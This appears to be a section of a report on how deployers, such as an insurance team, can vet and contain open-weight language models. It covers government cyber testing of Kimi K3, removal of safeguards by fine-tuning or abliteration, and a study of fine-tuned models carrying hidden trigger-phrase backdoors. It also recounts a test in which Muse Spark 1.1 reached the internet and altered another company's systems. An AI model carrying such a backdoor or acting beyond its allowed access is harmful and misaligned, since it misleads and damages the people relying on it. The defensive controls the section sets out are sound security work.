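The government has tested at least one open-weight model outside this programme. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how US and British government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2 per cent overall, compared with an average of 76.2 per cent for the top US models. The institutes measured how useful the model would be to an attacker. They did not search for backdoors, and their results can't show whether copies uploaded by other people can be trusted.

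MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that excluding open models from the review makes no sense, because they pose many of the same risks as closed models in ordinary use. MacCarthy also rejects the common objection that testing open models is pointless because anyone can strip out their safeguards within minutes. MacCarthy's reply is that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, for instance by fine-tuning, and that this is no reason to leave the safeguards out.

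The reply is a convincing case for testing the original model, since many companies will use it unmodified. But the objection still matters to deployers, because a government test of GLM-5.3 would reveal little about how an abliterated version responds to harmful requests. A repository would therefore have to test each modified version itself.

### Controls that a deployer still needs

A model admitted to a store may still be unsuitable for a particular job, which is why Iron Bank leaves the authority to operate with each programme. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) recommends a thorough risk assessment before any language model is added to an automated decision-making system. It also advises extra caution with fine-tuned models, because its experiments produced one that performed well but contained a hidden, targeted backdoor.

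The insurance team can run its model on a server that has no access to the internet or to the company's other systems. Malicious code in the model file that every scanner missed would then have nowhere to send the claims. Isolation is also useful when nobody has tampered with the model. MacCarthy describes a security test in which the testing company set up the environment wrongly, so Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's systems. The team should therefore test the isolation by trying to reach an outside address from the server.

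Limited permissions reduce the damage from a backdoor even if nobody finds it. If the model can read only the claim it is summarizing and can't approve payments, a trigger phrase can produce a misleading summary but can't release money. If the team later lets the model approve small claims automatically, limits of $500 per claim and $10,000 per day would restrict how much an attacker could steal before someone noticed.

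Monitoring can reveal problems that appear only in real use. The team could log every attempted network connection and have staff reread a sample of claims without seeing the model's summary. A random sample would probably miss a rare trigger, so the team should also check all the largest payments and look for phrases that recur in claims with unusually favourable summaries.

The team also has to repeat its checks when something around the model changes, even if the model's files stay the same. A new inference server can interpret an old template differently, and a new tool can give the model access to data it couldn't reach before. If the team keeps its test questions and the model's earlier answers, it can rerun the questions after each update and have someone review the differences before the new version handles real claims.
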